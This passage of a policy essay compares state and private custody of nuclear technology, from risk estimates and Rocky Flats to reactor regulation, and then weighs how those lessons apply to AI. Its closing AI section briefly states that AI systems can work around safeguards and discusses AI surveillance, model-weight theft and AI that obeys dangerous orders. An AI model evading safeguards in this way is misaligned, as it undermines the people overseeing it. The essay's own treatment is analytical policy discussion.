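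Ćirković and colleagues deal mainly with natural disasters and mention nuclear war only as an example of a man-made disaster. Reed applies the idea to nuclear weapons, assuming that many parallel worlds exist. If half of those worlds had a nuclear war that killed 95 per cent of their people, then about 95 per cent of everyone alive in the 2020s would be in a world without one. On this view, people should not be surprised that their world has had no nuclear war, and they can't infer from this that the risk was low.

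*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that this reasoning leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. People are much more likely to survive for a long time on a planet where deadly eruptions are rare, so their survival is evidence that such eruptions are rare. Survivors should expect their history to contain fewer eruptions than the true risk would normally produce, which raises their estimate of the risk. But their survival lowers it, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel over a long record.

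Thomas illustrates this with Jill, who lives on Mars and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill sees no fatal eruption in the Earth's long history and reasonably concludes that such eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same facts. The only difference is that he could not have seen a fatal eruption. Thomas argues that evidence someone could have had, but didn't, is irrelevant, so Jack should draw the same conclusion as Jill. Thomas admits that the full analysis depends on contested choices about how people should reason from their own existence, so a determined opponent could still resist it.

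Commenters in *Nuclear war anthropics* raise a simpler objection about nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would probably leave many people alive to notice it. If it killed half of humanity instead of 95 per cent, a third of the people in Reed's example would be living after a war. The anthropic shadow also doesn't apply to smaller events, because almost everyone would survive them. If the past 81 years had been as dangerous as Reed assumes, the world would probably have seen at least one accidental nuclear explosion or a single bomb used on a battlefield. The absence of such events is evidence that the danger was lower than he assumes, though it has the same limits as the rest of the record.

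### Published estimates of the risk

Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war by combining the probabilities of the steps that could lead to it. Engineers who assess a reactor list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply by the chance that each later safeguard fails. The cryptographer Martin Hellman has argued for applying this method to nuclear deterrence. The fit is imperfect, as he acknowledges, because crises vary in seriousness, while a reactor part such as a cooling pump is either working or broken.

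Hellman's own calculation, from 2008, covered only crises like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, one of which did. He guessed that a crisis of this kind had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and used the same range for the chance that this would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these together gives a risk of full-scale war of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, entirely because of the two guesses.

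Most other estimates come from asking people. Williams and colleagues collected several earlier surveys and ran the largest so far, of nuclear experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes the tournament of 169 forecasters that produced the 2022 figures below.

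| Who and when | Event | Median forecast | Equivalent yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Any use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts on catastrophic risk, 2022 | Nuclear weapons cut the world's population by a tenth by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
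| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Much of the variation comes from differences between the questions, since a single nuclear attack is more likely than a war that kills 10 million people. But people also disagreed widely about the same question. In 2024 the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent, or about 0.05 to 1 per cent a year, and the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. The median estimate in a sample of the American public was 10 per cent.

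The typical expert or superforecaster spent about nine hours on the 2024 forecasts, but the forecasts aren't independent of the historical record. Many people who gave low figures did so partly because no one had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Treating their forecasts as further evidence would count the same 81 years twice. The evidence that some forecasters are reliably better than others also comes mostly from questions about the next one to six months, not the next 20 years.

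Short-term forecasts are easier to check, at least in principle. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists several from the autumn of 2022, when American officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 per cent chance of a Russian nuclear detonation there within a year, and Good Judgment gave 5 per cent. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of imminent global nuclear war at 17 per cent. Neither event happened, but that doesn't refute the forecasts, since an event with a 16 per cent chance fails to happen 84 per cent of the time. Bunn also cites American agencies' estimate of a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, but the counteroffensive never came close enough to Crimea to test this estimate.

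Even very good forecasters can disagree enormously about nuclear risk. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Recent rankings of global dangers don't settle how likely nuclear war is either. In October 2026, a Lancet commission of 37 experts put nuclear war and malicious uses of AI at the top of 17 threats to health (Benton, 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*). But the commission compared threats by the years of healthy life that could be lost, so a very unlikely event can rank high if it would kill enough people.

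Most recent estimates put the yearly risk of a large nuclear war somewhere between 0.05 and 1 per cent. Any risk in that range is comfortably compatible with 81 years without such a war.

### Comparing one custodian with another

Using the record to argue for state control also requires an estimate of how likely the same record would have been under a different custodian. Suppose governments ran a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, which gave them a 67 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years. Another custodian with a yearly risk of 3 per cent would have had an 8 per cent chance, so the record would be eight times as likely under governments. If the other custodian's risk were 1 per cent, the record would be only one and a half times as likely under governments. If the two risks were equal, the record would not be evidence for either custodian. If the other custodian's risk were 0.1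 per cent, governments would have been the more dangerous choice, even though no war happened.

The past 81 years provide, at best, a rough estimate of how likely governments with nuclear arsenals are to avoid nuclear war. We can't estimate this for any other kind of custodian, because only governments have held nuclear arsenals.

The record is also too short to reveal fairly large differences in care. The typical expert in the 2024 survey thought that six feasible policies would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The policies included an emergency communications network for all the nuclear-armed states and reviews of each country's safeguards against accidental use. Removing the American president's sole authority to order a launch was also on the list, but respondents thought it relatively less important, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*.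 If these experts are right, governments have left much avoidable risk in place. But halving a yearly risk of 0.25 per cent would have raised the chance of 81 years without nuclear war only from about 82 to 90 per cent, so a custodian twice as safe as these governments would most likely have had the same record.

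## Would other custodians have done better?

Only governments have held nuclear arsenals, but private companies have owned reactors, uranium mines and factories that used radium. Their record gives some idea of whether other custodians of nuclear technology would have been safer or more honest. Critics of state control would expect the companies to have done better than the government, and its defenders would expect the opposite. Ownership may also matter less than whether independent overseers can inspect the work, publish their findings and halt operations.

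### A federal plant near Denver

Starting in 1946, Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors regulate nuclear and worker safety at their own sites, according to *Observations on Using External Agencies to Regulate Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The weapons plants therefore had almost no outside safety oversight for more than forty years.

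One of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, began making the plutonium cores of American bombs in 1952. A fire there in 1957 released plutonium into the air. The public learned how much had escaped only after another fire in 1969, when independent scientists tested the soil outside the plant and the AEC had to explain their findings.

On 6 June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the Rocky Flats plant, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell International ran the plant for the Department of Energy. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), the panel of Colorado citizens who heard the evidence, described how self-regulation had worked there. In 1985 the department had about 55 employees at the plant, and only two of them worked on the environment and safety, both part-time. When Rockwell wanted to tell regulators or reporters something, it usually drafted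 a letter, and a department official had it retyped on the department's letterhead. The department paid Rockwell millions of dollars in performance bonuses but left environmental compliance out of the criteria. It also refused nearly every request from the EPA and the state health department to inspect the plant, citing national security or a lack of jurisdiction.

These are allegations, and a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three from the department, but prosecutors were already negotiating a plea bargain and never brought the charges. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten counts of mishandling toxic waste and paid $18.5 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reported a House subcommittee's finding that this was $4 million less than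 the company had earned at the plant in the years the charges covered. The prosecutors replied that they could not prove the most serious allegations, and that no violation Rockwell admitted had put anyone outside the plant in imminent danger. But the subcommittee agreed with the jurors that the department had assigned very few people to environmental oversight.

Rocky Flats had outside regulators, the EPA and the state. The jurors thought both had been lax, but the law had also given them little power, because one federal agency could not fine another until Congress allowed such fines for hazardous waste violations in 1992. In 1988 Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can inspect weapons plants and make recommendations but cannot give orders. The Department of Energy promised in 1993 to hand worker safety over to outside regulators within ten years. By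 1998 its position was unclear, according to GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998). By 2002 officials were calling it "neutral".

### The clean-up bill

GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) attributes $538.6 billion of the federal government's $667.3 billion in expected environmental costs to the Department of Energy. Most of that comes from making nuclear weapons. Hanford is the most expensive site. According to Exchange Monitor, the department had already spent $65 billion there when it estimated in 2025 that finishing the cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589.4 billion and last until 2086.

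These figures estimate what the planned clean-up will cost. They don't measure harm to people, and they change when the plans do. The high estimate for Hanford was $640 billion three years earlier, and it fell after the department and Washington State reached an agreement (Cary, in *Up to $590 billion still needed to clean up Hanford Site*). GAO thinks the department could save up to $210 billion more by mixing the less radioactive part of the tank waste with a cement-like grout. At Rocky Flats, officials in the 1990s expected the clean-up to take more than 60 years and cost over $30 billion. A contractor finished it in 2005 for about $7 billion, under a contract that paid more for finishing early. The department had once paid Rockwell to ignore the environment, and it got a much better result when it changed what it paid for.

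Dismantling a commercial reactor typically costs between half a billion and a billion dollars, far less than cleaning up Hanford, and the owner has to save the money in advance. But this comparison is unfair to the government. Extracting plutonium left Hanford with about 56 million gallons of liquid waste in underground tanks, while a power station's used fuel stays solid. Hanford also produced much of its waste hurriedly and in secret, before the United States had modern environmental laws. And utilities have not had to handle the final disposal of their fuel. They paid the government a fee to start taking it away in 1998, but the government never did, and taxpayers have since paid the utilities more than $10 billion in damages.

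A closer match for Hanford is West Valley, in New York State, where a private company began extracting plutonium and uranium from used fuel in 1966. It stopped in 1972 to expand the plant, decided that new safety requirements would make reopening too expensive, and left the state about 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid. Congress put the Department of Energy in charge of the clean-up in 1980, and the department has spent more than $3 billion on it. West Valley was much smaller than Hanford, but it suggests that the technology explains a good part of the difference in clean-up costs between weapons plants and power stations.

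### Reactors that need a licence

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed private reactors from 1954 while also promoting them. By 1974 critics had attacked its safety rules so strongly that Congress gave the two jobs to different agencies, as AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* recounts. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) owned no reactors but had the power to shut them down.

Five years later it failed to prevent the worst accident at an American power reactor. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A misleading light led the operators to think the valve had closed, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio reactor in 1977. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned that operators might react wrongly, but the warning never reached Pennsylvania,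 a problem the AEC's weapons engineers would have recognised.

The containment building held, and people living nearby received an average dose smaller than a chest X-ray. Within seven months a presidential commission published a report blaming the NRC as well as the company. The NRC then tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans, and put more full-time inspectors in the plants. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams from other companies to examine each plant and then grades it. A poor grade can raise the owner's insurance premium. The companies had a strong reason to police one another, because another meltdown might have closed all their reactors. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since.

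But the NRC has also been slow to act. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the industry had captured its regulator and that serious safety problems were going unaddressed. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor, where the valve had stuck in 1977, because they suspected cracks. Their managers let it run until the next February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

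Commercial reactors and weapons plants differ in ownership, purpose, technology and secrecy as well as oversight, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a better comparison with the weapons plants because the federal government owns it too, but its power reactors need NRC licences. In 1985, after employees had raised thousands of safety complaints, the TVA shut all five of its working reactors and could not restart them without the NRC's approval. One stayed closed until 2007. The government ran these reactors badly, as it did Rocky Flats, but in this case an outside regulator could keep them shut until the TVA fixed the problems.

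The US Navy's reactors are the best counterexample to the oversight hypothesis. The Navy has run them since 1955 without a known reactor accident, although they need no NRC licence and the weapons safety board has no authority over them. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme for three decades, was responsible for both building the reactors and keeping them safe. His representatives in shipyards and factories reported directly to him. In 1991 congressional auditors who often criticised the Department of Energy found no significant deficiencies at the programme's sites. The Navy had unusual reasons to be careful, since its crews lived beside the reactors and a single accident could have closed foreign ports to its ships. Still, its record shows that a secretive government programme can regulate itself well.

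### What private companies did with radiation

From 1917 the United States Radium Corporation hired young women in New Jersey to coat watch dials with glowing radium paint. Instructors taught them to shape the brush with their lips, so they swallowed a little radium each time, while the company's chemists worked behind lead screens. In 1924 the company asked Cecil Drinker, a Harvard scientist, to investigate. Drinker found dangerous contamination, but the company sent the state labour department a false summary saying every worker was in perfect condition. Five dying women settled their lawsuit in 1928 for $10,000 each and a pension. Researchers later measured the radium in about 2,400 people, most of them dial workers, and found that 64 had developed bone cancer.

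This is much like what the AEC did with the plutonium injections, including the fear of lawsuits, but the company had neither a secrecy law to help it nor the Cold War as an excuse. The market was slow to punish such conduct. In Illinois, the Radium Dial Company fought its sick workers' claims until 1939, by which time it had left the state. Its former president had opened a competing factory a few streets from its old plant, and that factory stayed in business until 1978.

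Neither the uranium companies nor the AEC did much to protect miners from radon, although European doctors had known since the nineteenth century that men in such mines died of lung disease. An official with no stake in producing uranium had to force a change. In 1967 Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, set a strict limit on radon exposure over the objections of both the companies and the AEC.

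Companies have also tried to avoid paying for the damage. Kerr-McGee, which had mined uranium on Navajo land, moved its valuable oil and gas business into a new company and left the old one with the environmental debts. A judge ruled in 2013 that this was fraudulent. The resulting settlement of $5.15 billion included almost $1 billion for cleaning up about 50 mines.

### Who pays for an accident?

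In principle, the threat of lawsuits should make companies careful without any regulator. Congress largely removed that threat from nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, because manufacturers and insurers would not go ahead otherwise. An AEC study that year had estimated that the worst possible reactor accident would kill about 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Act required reactor owners to buy the $60 million of private insurance then available and added $500 million from the government. It capped everyone's liability at the total, $560 million.

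Reactor owners now carry much more of the risk. Each must buy $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident all of them would have to pay into a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle claims above that.

The weapons contractors are better protected. If people near a plant win damages from the company that runs it, the government pays, even if the company was grossly negligent. *Beyond the Buildings at the place called “Rocky Flats”* (Buffer, 2003) describes the plant's contractors as "protected from most financial risks". About 15,000 nearby property owners spent 26 years suing Rockwell and its predecessor at the plant, Dow Chemical, before settling for $375 million (*$375 Million Settlement for Rocky Flats Nuke Plant*, Courthouse News). The Department of Energy reimbursed both companies.

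Making contractors fully liable would probably have helped only a little. Critics of state control can fairly say that contractors were careless partly because taxpayers covered their losses, but the radium companies had no such protection and were no more careful. Lawsuits work poorly when a disease takes decades to appear, when nobody can prove its cause, or when the damage exceeds the company's assets, and all three are common with radiation.

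### Did regulators hold back cheap nuclear power?

Critics also blame the government for nuclear electricity that Americans never got. James Erwin, writing in The Hill, gives no figures for this loss, but it could be very large. A 2023 study in *Science* attributed 460,000 American deaths between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal-fired power stations. If nuclear power had replaced a tenth of that coal, it might have prevented about 46,000 deaths, far more than anyone has attributed to accidents at American reactors, including those at weapons plants.

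There is good evidence that regulation raised costs. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected the construction costs of hundreds of reactors, excluding interest and adjusting for inflation. American reactors that utilities finished before Three Mile Island cost roughly $600 to $2,500 per kilowatt. Those finished afterwards cost $1,800 to $11,000, partly because new rules made builders redo work. Operators must also keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the legal limit. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the Department of Energy's nuclear office, thinks regulators have often applied this rule too strictly.

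But regulation was not the only cause, and probably not the main one. Costs were rising steeply before the accident. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, largely because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and interest rates were high. Georgia's two newest reactors, which the NRC approved under a licensing process designed to be faster, cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. Their builders had started with an unfinished design and inexperienced suppliers. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) that ALARA had cost the industry money but had not been "incredibly problematic".

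The high cost of American reactors is a poor argument against state control. France kept its costs much lower, and South Korea brought its costs down over time. In both countries a state-owned utility built the same few designs repeatedly, while America's mostly private utilities each ordered something slightly different.

Erwin's claim that the AEC could have brought the price of electricity close to zero is wrong. Fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so even if it were free, customers would still be paying for the plant. His claim that the AEC's behaviour turned the public against nuclear energy is more plausible. He credits the NRC with letting companies build most of today's reactors, and thinks public anger at the AEC then affected the NRC too. If that is even partly right, the AEC's weak oversight of itself in the 1950s helped to produce the strict rules that the industry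 later complained about.

The NRC is now relaxing those rules. In July 2026 it proposed dropping ALARA while keeping the legal dose limits, according to Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026). *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Sonal Patel, 2026) describes a separate 553-page proposal that would rewrite much of the licensing process.

### What libertarian theory allows

None of these private companies owned a bomb. Some libertarians have considered whether anyone should, and the best-known answer gives no support to private ownership. The economist Murray Rothbard wanted to abolish the state altogether. Rothbard (1963), in *War, Peace, and the State*, argues as follows:

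1. People may use violence only against someone who is attacking a person or their property, and never against bystanders.
2. A rifle can be aimed at the attacker alone, but a nuclear weapon cannot.
3. So using a nuclear weapon, or threatening to, is a crime whoever does it and whatever the reason.
4. Nuclear disarmament is therefore the most important political goal there is.

Rothbard uses this argument to condemn every government with nuclear weapons, and it would also apply to any company that took them over. Its weakest step is the claim that nuclear weapons cannot be aimed at aggressors alone. A nuclear depth charge used against a submarine in mid-ocean might kill only the crew, though Rothbard allows exceptions only for extremely rare cases. The argument is much stronger against the weapons that matter most for deterrence, because deterrence usually works by threatening cities. Someone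 who judges actions by their results could still reply that threatening millions of people is acceptable if it prevents a war that would kill them, but Rothbard's rule does not allow this.

Not all libertarians have followed him. The French economist Bertrand Lemennicier argued that a cartel of nuclear states is unstable, like any cartel, and that other states will need the bomb more as it gets cheaper. A critic replied in Mises Wire that Lemennicier simply assumes nuclear weapons can be purely defensive, and that libertarians should not want states to have them.

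The philosopher Michael Huemer, also an anarchist, is more troubled by what happens when mass destruction becomes cheap. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, points out that technology keeps giving people larger effects for less money and effort, and that almost anything powerful enough to do great good can also do great harm. Eventually a single person might be able to kill everyone. Among eight billion people, someone would want to. Huemer considers three defences:

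- **Controlling the dangerous technologies.** This has worked so far because there are few of them, nuclear weapons above all, but governments may not be able to recognise every new one in time.
- **Building protection against them.** Destroying things is usually easier and cheaper than protecting them.
- **Watching everyone all the time, officials included.** This might work, but it is the tyranny of the title.

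Huemer asked readers for a better answer. One suggested making manufacturers liable for what their customers do, so that manufacturers would check buyers carefully. The history of nuclear liability is discouraging, since Congress capped liability because companies would not accept it in full. Also, no company could pay the damages if its product ended the world. Another reader objected that governments have been the most effective tool yet for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that this leaves open what to do about dangerous individuals.

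He is still an anarchist. In July 2026 he published another argument for life without a state, including national defence without one, in Huemer and Fileva's *Fake Noûs*. His problem is a reason to control who can get a dangerous technology, and someone has to enforce that control, but it doesn't justify the enforcer owning the technology or the companies that make it. Nuclear weapons are an easier case than the one he describes, because fissile material is so hard to make.

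### Ownership or oversight?

The cases can be set side by side, although there are few of them and they differ in many other ways.

| Case | Owner | Outside check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radium dial factories, 1920s | Private | Almost none | Dozens of cancers, false report to the state |
| Uranium mines before 1967 | Mostly private | Weak | Hundreds of deaths |
| Rocky Flats before 1989 | Federal, with private contractors | Regulators with little power | Concealed pollution, criminal convictions |
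| West Valley, 1966–1972 | Private operator | AEC licence | Abandoned waste |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private | NRC licence | Meltdown, very little harm to the public, major reforms |
| TVA reactors, 1985 | Federal | NRC licence | Long shutdown before any serious release |
| Navy reactors since 1955 | Federal | Almost none | No known reactor accident |

Ownership explains little, since private and federal owners both appear among the worst cases. Oversight explains more, because the greatest harm came where nobody outside could stop the work, while few people were hurt at reactors with an independent regulator, even when the owners made serious mistakes. West Valley was licensed, but its regulator, the AEC, also supplied more than half of its fuel and wanted the business to succeed. The Navy is an exception to the pattern of harm without outside oversight. A licence did not prevent the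 meltdown at Three Mile Island or the hole at Davis-Besse, so the evidence best supports the modest claim that an independent regulator with the power to close a plant tends to limit the damage and speed up the repairs.

Ownership may still matter indirectly, because a government can weaken oversight of its own plants more easily than a company can. In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that it was having more difficulty getting information from the Department of Energy than at any time in its history. In six months the department had explicitly refused eight requests, some for reports and meetings that the board's staff had had access to for years. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, the board could not review the electrical testers that protect the weapons from stray current. Department officials said that some of the material was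 preliminary or concerned buildings outside the board's authority. The board's authority is limited, but this reasoning lets the department decide what its own inspectors need to see.

The board is the only independent federal overseer of about 100 weapons facilities. GAO warned in 2025 that the board might soon have one member instead of five and lose the power to make recommendations. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) blames the White House for not nominating enough members, and connects the conflict over access with the department's push to make more weapons. In late November the board still lacked full access to the Nevada nuclear site, according to Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026).

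Private ownership does not protect oversight from a government that wants quick results, either. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental commercial reactors, aiming to have them running by 4 July 2026. Their owners could get the department's approval instead of an NRC licence. Brumfiel of NPR found that officials had rewritten the department's safety orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. They had cut about two-thirds of the pages, reduced more than 500 pages on security to 23, and raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an accident investigation. The department said it was committed to the highest safety standards, and it published the orders a month after NPR revealed them. It now both promotes and regulates these private reactors, a dual role the AEC had until 1974.

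## How far do lessons about nuclear weapons apply to AI?

Companies and governments have both handled radioactive material, so it is fairly easy to compare them as custodians. Applying the results to AI is harder, because software differs from plutonium in ways that affect nearly every lesson. American officials often apply nuclear lessons to AI casually. As Gibbons notes, Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025, and a congressional commission had recommended a programme on the same model the year before.

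### What researchers have borrowed from nuclear history

Researchers have been more careful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University in Sweden, reviewed 43 academic and policy works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched two large databases of journals, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. The works fall into four groups:

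- **The early years.** These studies cover attempts to control fission from its discovery in 1938 to the early 1950s, including Szilard's campaign for secrecy and the Baruch Plan.
- **Rivalry between states.** Some of these works adapt deterrence to AI. Under one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", countries would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to attack the computers and other facilities it needs.
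- **International institutions.** The most popular model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.
- **Safety rules at home.** These works study how governments regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance.

Most researchers who discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, and many think copying any single institution would be a mistake. Software is harder to inspect than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, private companies lead the field, and there has been no shared shock like Hiroshima.

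Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite such differences, in ways that do not require the two technologies to be much alike. Nuclear strategy gives people precise language for describing races and deterrence. Failed plans serve as warnings, and even a successful nuclear policy is instructive if it turns out not to work for AI. Serious people once proposed handing the bomb to an international authority, which makes it easier to discuss equally drastic plans for AI.

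That is a good defence of nuclear history as a source of ideas, but a weaker one of nuclear history as evidence. Hatz included only works that drew recommendations from it, so the review can't show how often the comparison misleads people. Also, none of the four groups is about how well governments looked after the weapons they owned. To predict that a government would handle AI as it handled the bomb, someone has to show that whatever caused the nuclear outcome would be present with AI too. Some of the main lessons pass that test and others don't:

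| Lesson from the nuclear record | With AI | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials use secrecy to hide harm and embarrassment | Survives | They would have the same motives |
| Organisations are slow to fix dangers they know about | Survives | Admitting a fault is costly for any owner |
| Independent oversight matters more than ownership | Survives | Governments and companies both make mistakes they would rather not publish |
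| Scarce material limits who can have the technology | Weakens | Models are easy to copy, though advanced chips are hard to make |
| Deterrence and a taboo prevent use | Weakens | People use AI constantly, and rivals can't easily see each other's progress |
| Engineers can make the device safe | Weakens | AI systems can work around safeguards |
| The technology is little use for controlling citizens | Reverses | AI can watch and censor people |
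| Staff can refuse a dangerous order | Reverses | Obedient AI would carry it out |

### A product that everyone uses

Patel objects to the nuclear comparison mainly because a bomb does one thing, while AI, like industrialisation, changes the whole economy. He argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that if governments had applied the nuclear logic to the industrial revolution, they could have requisitioned any factory and ruined any owner who refused to cooperate. Industry eventually produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and the atomic bomb, but free societies banned or regulated particular weapons rather than taking such power over industry.

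Industrialisation is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for most of what AI does. Few people ever needed plutonium for their work, so a state monopoly on it affected few people. A state monopoly on frontier AI would cover a tool that people use for writing, programming and research. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes one of the company's models as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

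The comparison with industry is less helpful for AI's most dangerous uses. Weapons bans work best when production takes a large factory that inspectors can find, but a ban on using AI to design a virus might only punish people after the virus had spread. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) treats AI as similar to nuclear technology in its worst possible outcomes and to industrial technology in its ordinary effects. That seems right, and it suggests that the rules for a few dangerous capabilities should be much stricter than the rules for everything else.

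Two common explanations for the absence of nuclear war, taboo and deterrence, do not apply well to AI because people use it all the time. Everyone can see when someone breaks the taboo by exploding a nuclear weapon, but a taboo on AI could cover only particular uses, which would be harder to define and detect. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful AI model. The harm from AI may also build up slowly. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares AI more to a nuclear winter, with uncertain effects spreading through society, than to the explosion itself. Such harm is hard to deter by threatening retaliation, because it may be unclear who caused it or when it began.

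Governments could usually tell when a rival had tested a bomb. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive dust on paper filters after the first Soviet test. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the result. No comparable test would detect a superintelligent AI in a foreign data centre, and experts might disagree for months about whether such a system existed. This is a serious problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a country would have to know when to carry out its threat.

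### A model can be copied

A government can count its nuclear weapons to check whether any are missing. Leonid Smirnov, who stole uranium from a Russian plant a little at a time, ended up with far less than a bomb requires. AI companies have to protect a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Someone who copied the weights would have the whole model, and the owner, who would still have it too, might not notice the theft.

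Makrehchi considers speed of spread the key difference between the two technologies, because a model spreads easily once its weights are out. Many developers publish their weights on purpose, and Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they then lose control of the model. This weakens one of the better arguments for state custody, which is that governments helped keep the bomb to nine countries. They could do so largely because bomb material is hard to make.

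Governments could control advanced computer chips partly as they control uranium, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Several works in Hatz's review therefore propose tracking and restricting them. Sastry and colleagues, who set out the idea in most detail, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that restricting chips does much less to control a trained model already released.

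Copying also limits what nationalisation could achieve. After 1946 the American government could own every bomb and every plant in the country that made bomb material. If it took over the leading AI companies, it would own the best models but not Chinese models or the slightly older ones that anyone can download. Patel expects other developers to match any given frontier model within about a year. The government would therefore gain a lead that it could keep only by continuing to run the companies well.

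### Watching and censoring citizens

A government could use AI to find dissidents, censor newspapers or win elections, so it could gain from harming its own citizens on purpose. Nuclear weapons are useless for these purposes. Apart from a few thousand experiments on people, nuclear states mostly harmed their own citizens as a side effect of making and testing weapons meant for use against other countries.

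Patel points out that much mass surveillance is already legal in the United States. He says the government can obtain, in bulk and without a warrant, the data that people share with banks, phone companies and email providers. This claim is too broad, because the Supreme Court has required a warrant for some of that data, such as long-term phone location records, since 2018. But officials can still obtain much of the rest without one, and AI could go through all of it.

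Nuclear restraint offers little reassurance about how a state would use AI on its own citizens, because it mainly protected other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union held back partly because each could destroy the other, but citizens cannot threaten their government in that way. They rely on courts, elections and the press, which took decades to help the uranium miners and the patients injected with plutonium, most of whom had died by then. The critics' case is therefore stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

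This argument is against unchecked government use of AI, and only indirectly against government ownership. Patel expects downloadable models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028. A government could then run one of those even if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all refused to help. In that case, keeping the companies private would protect people much less than laws on what officials may do with AI. Companies could also use AI to spy on their users or influence what they believe, so the laws would have to cover companies too.

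### Staff who never refuse

If developers learn to make AI reliably do what its owner wants, governments will have what Patel calls "extremely obedient employees". He thinks this could remove a safeguard, because some disasters would have happened if people had not refused to go along with them. He cites Petrov and the East German guards who did not shoot as people crossed the Berlin Wall in 1989.

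The examples of Petrov and the Berlin Wall guards are weaker than they look. Petrov could not launch anything. The guards had no order to fire into the crowd on the night the Wall opened. The officer in charge of the first crossing to open raised the barrier on his own initiative after his superiors gave him no useful instructions. Arkhipov's objection on the submarine B-59 is a better example.

Less dramatic forms of resistance may matter even more. Hanford's manager expected his safety staff to oppose a second Green Run. Bob Peurifoy spent years pressing the Pentagon about unsafe bombs and eventually briefed a senator. A secret programme needs thousands of workers, any of whom can object, work slowly or talk to a reporter. One staffed mainly by obedient AI would need far fewer people, so state custody of AI could be more dangerous than state custody of the bomb, even if the officials and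 laws were equally good.

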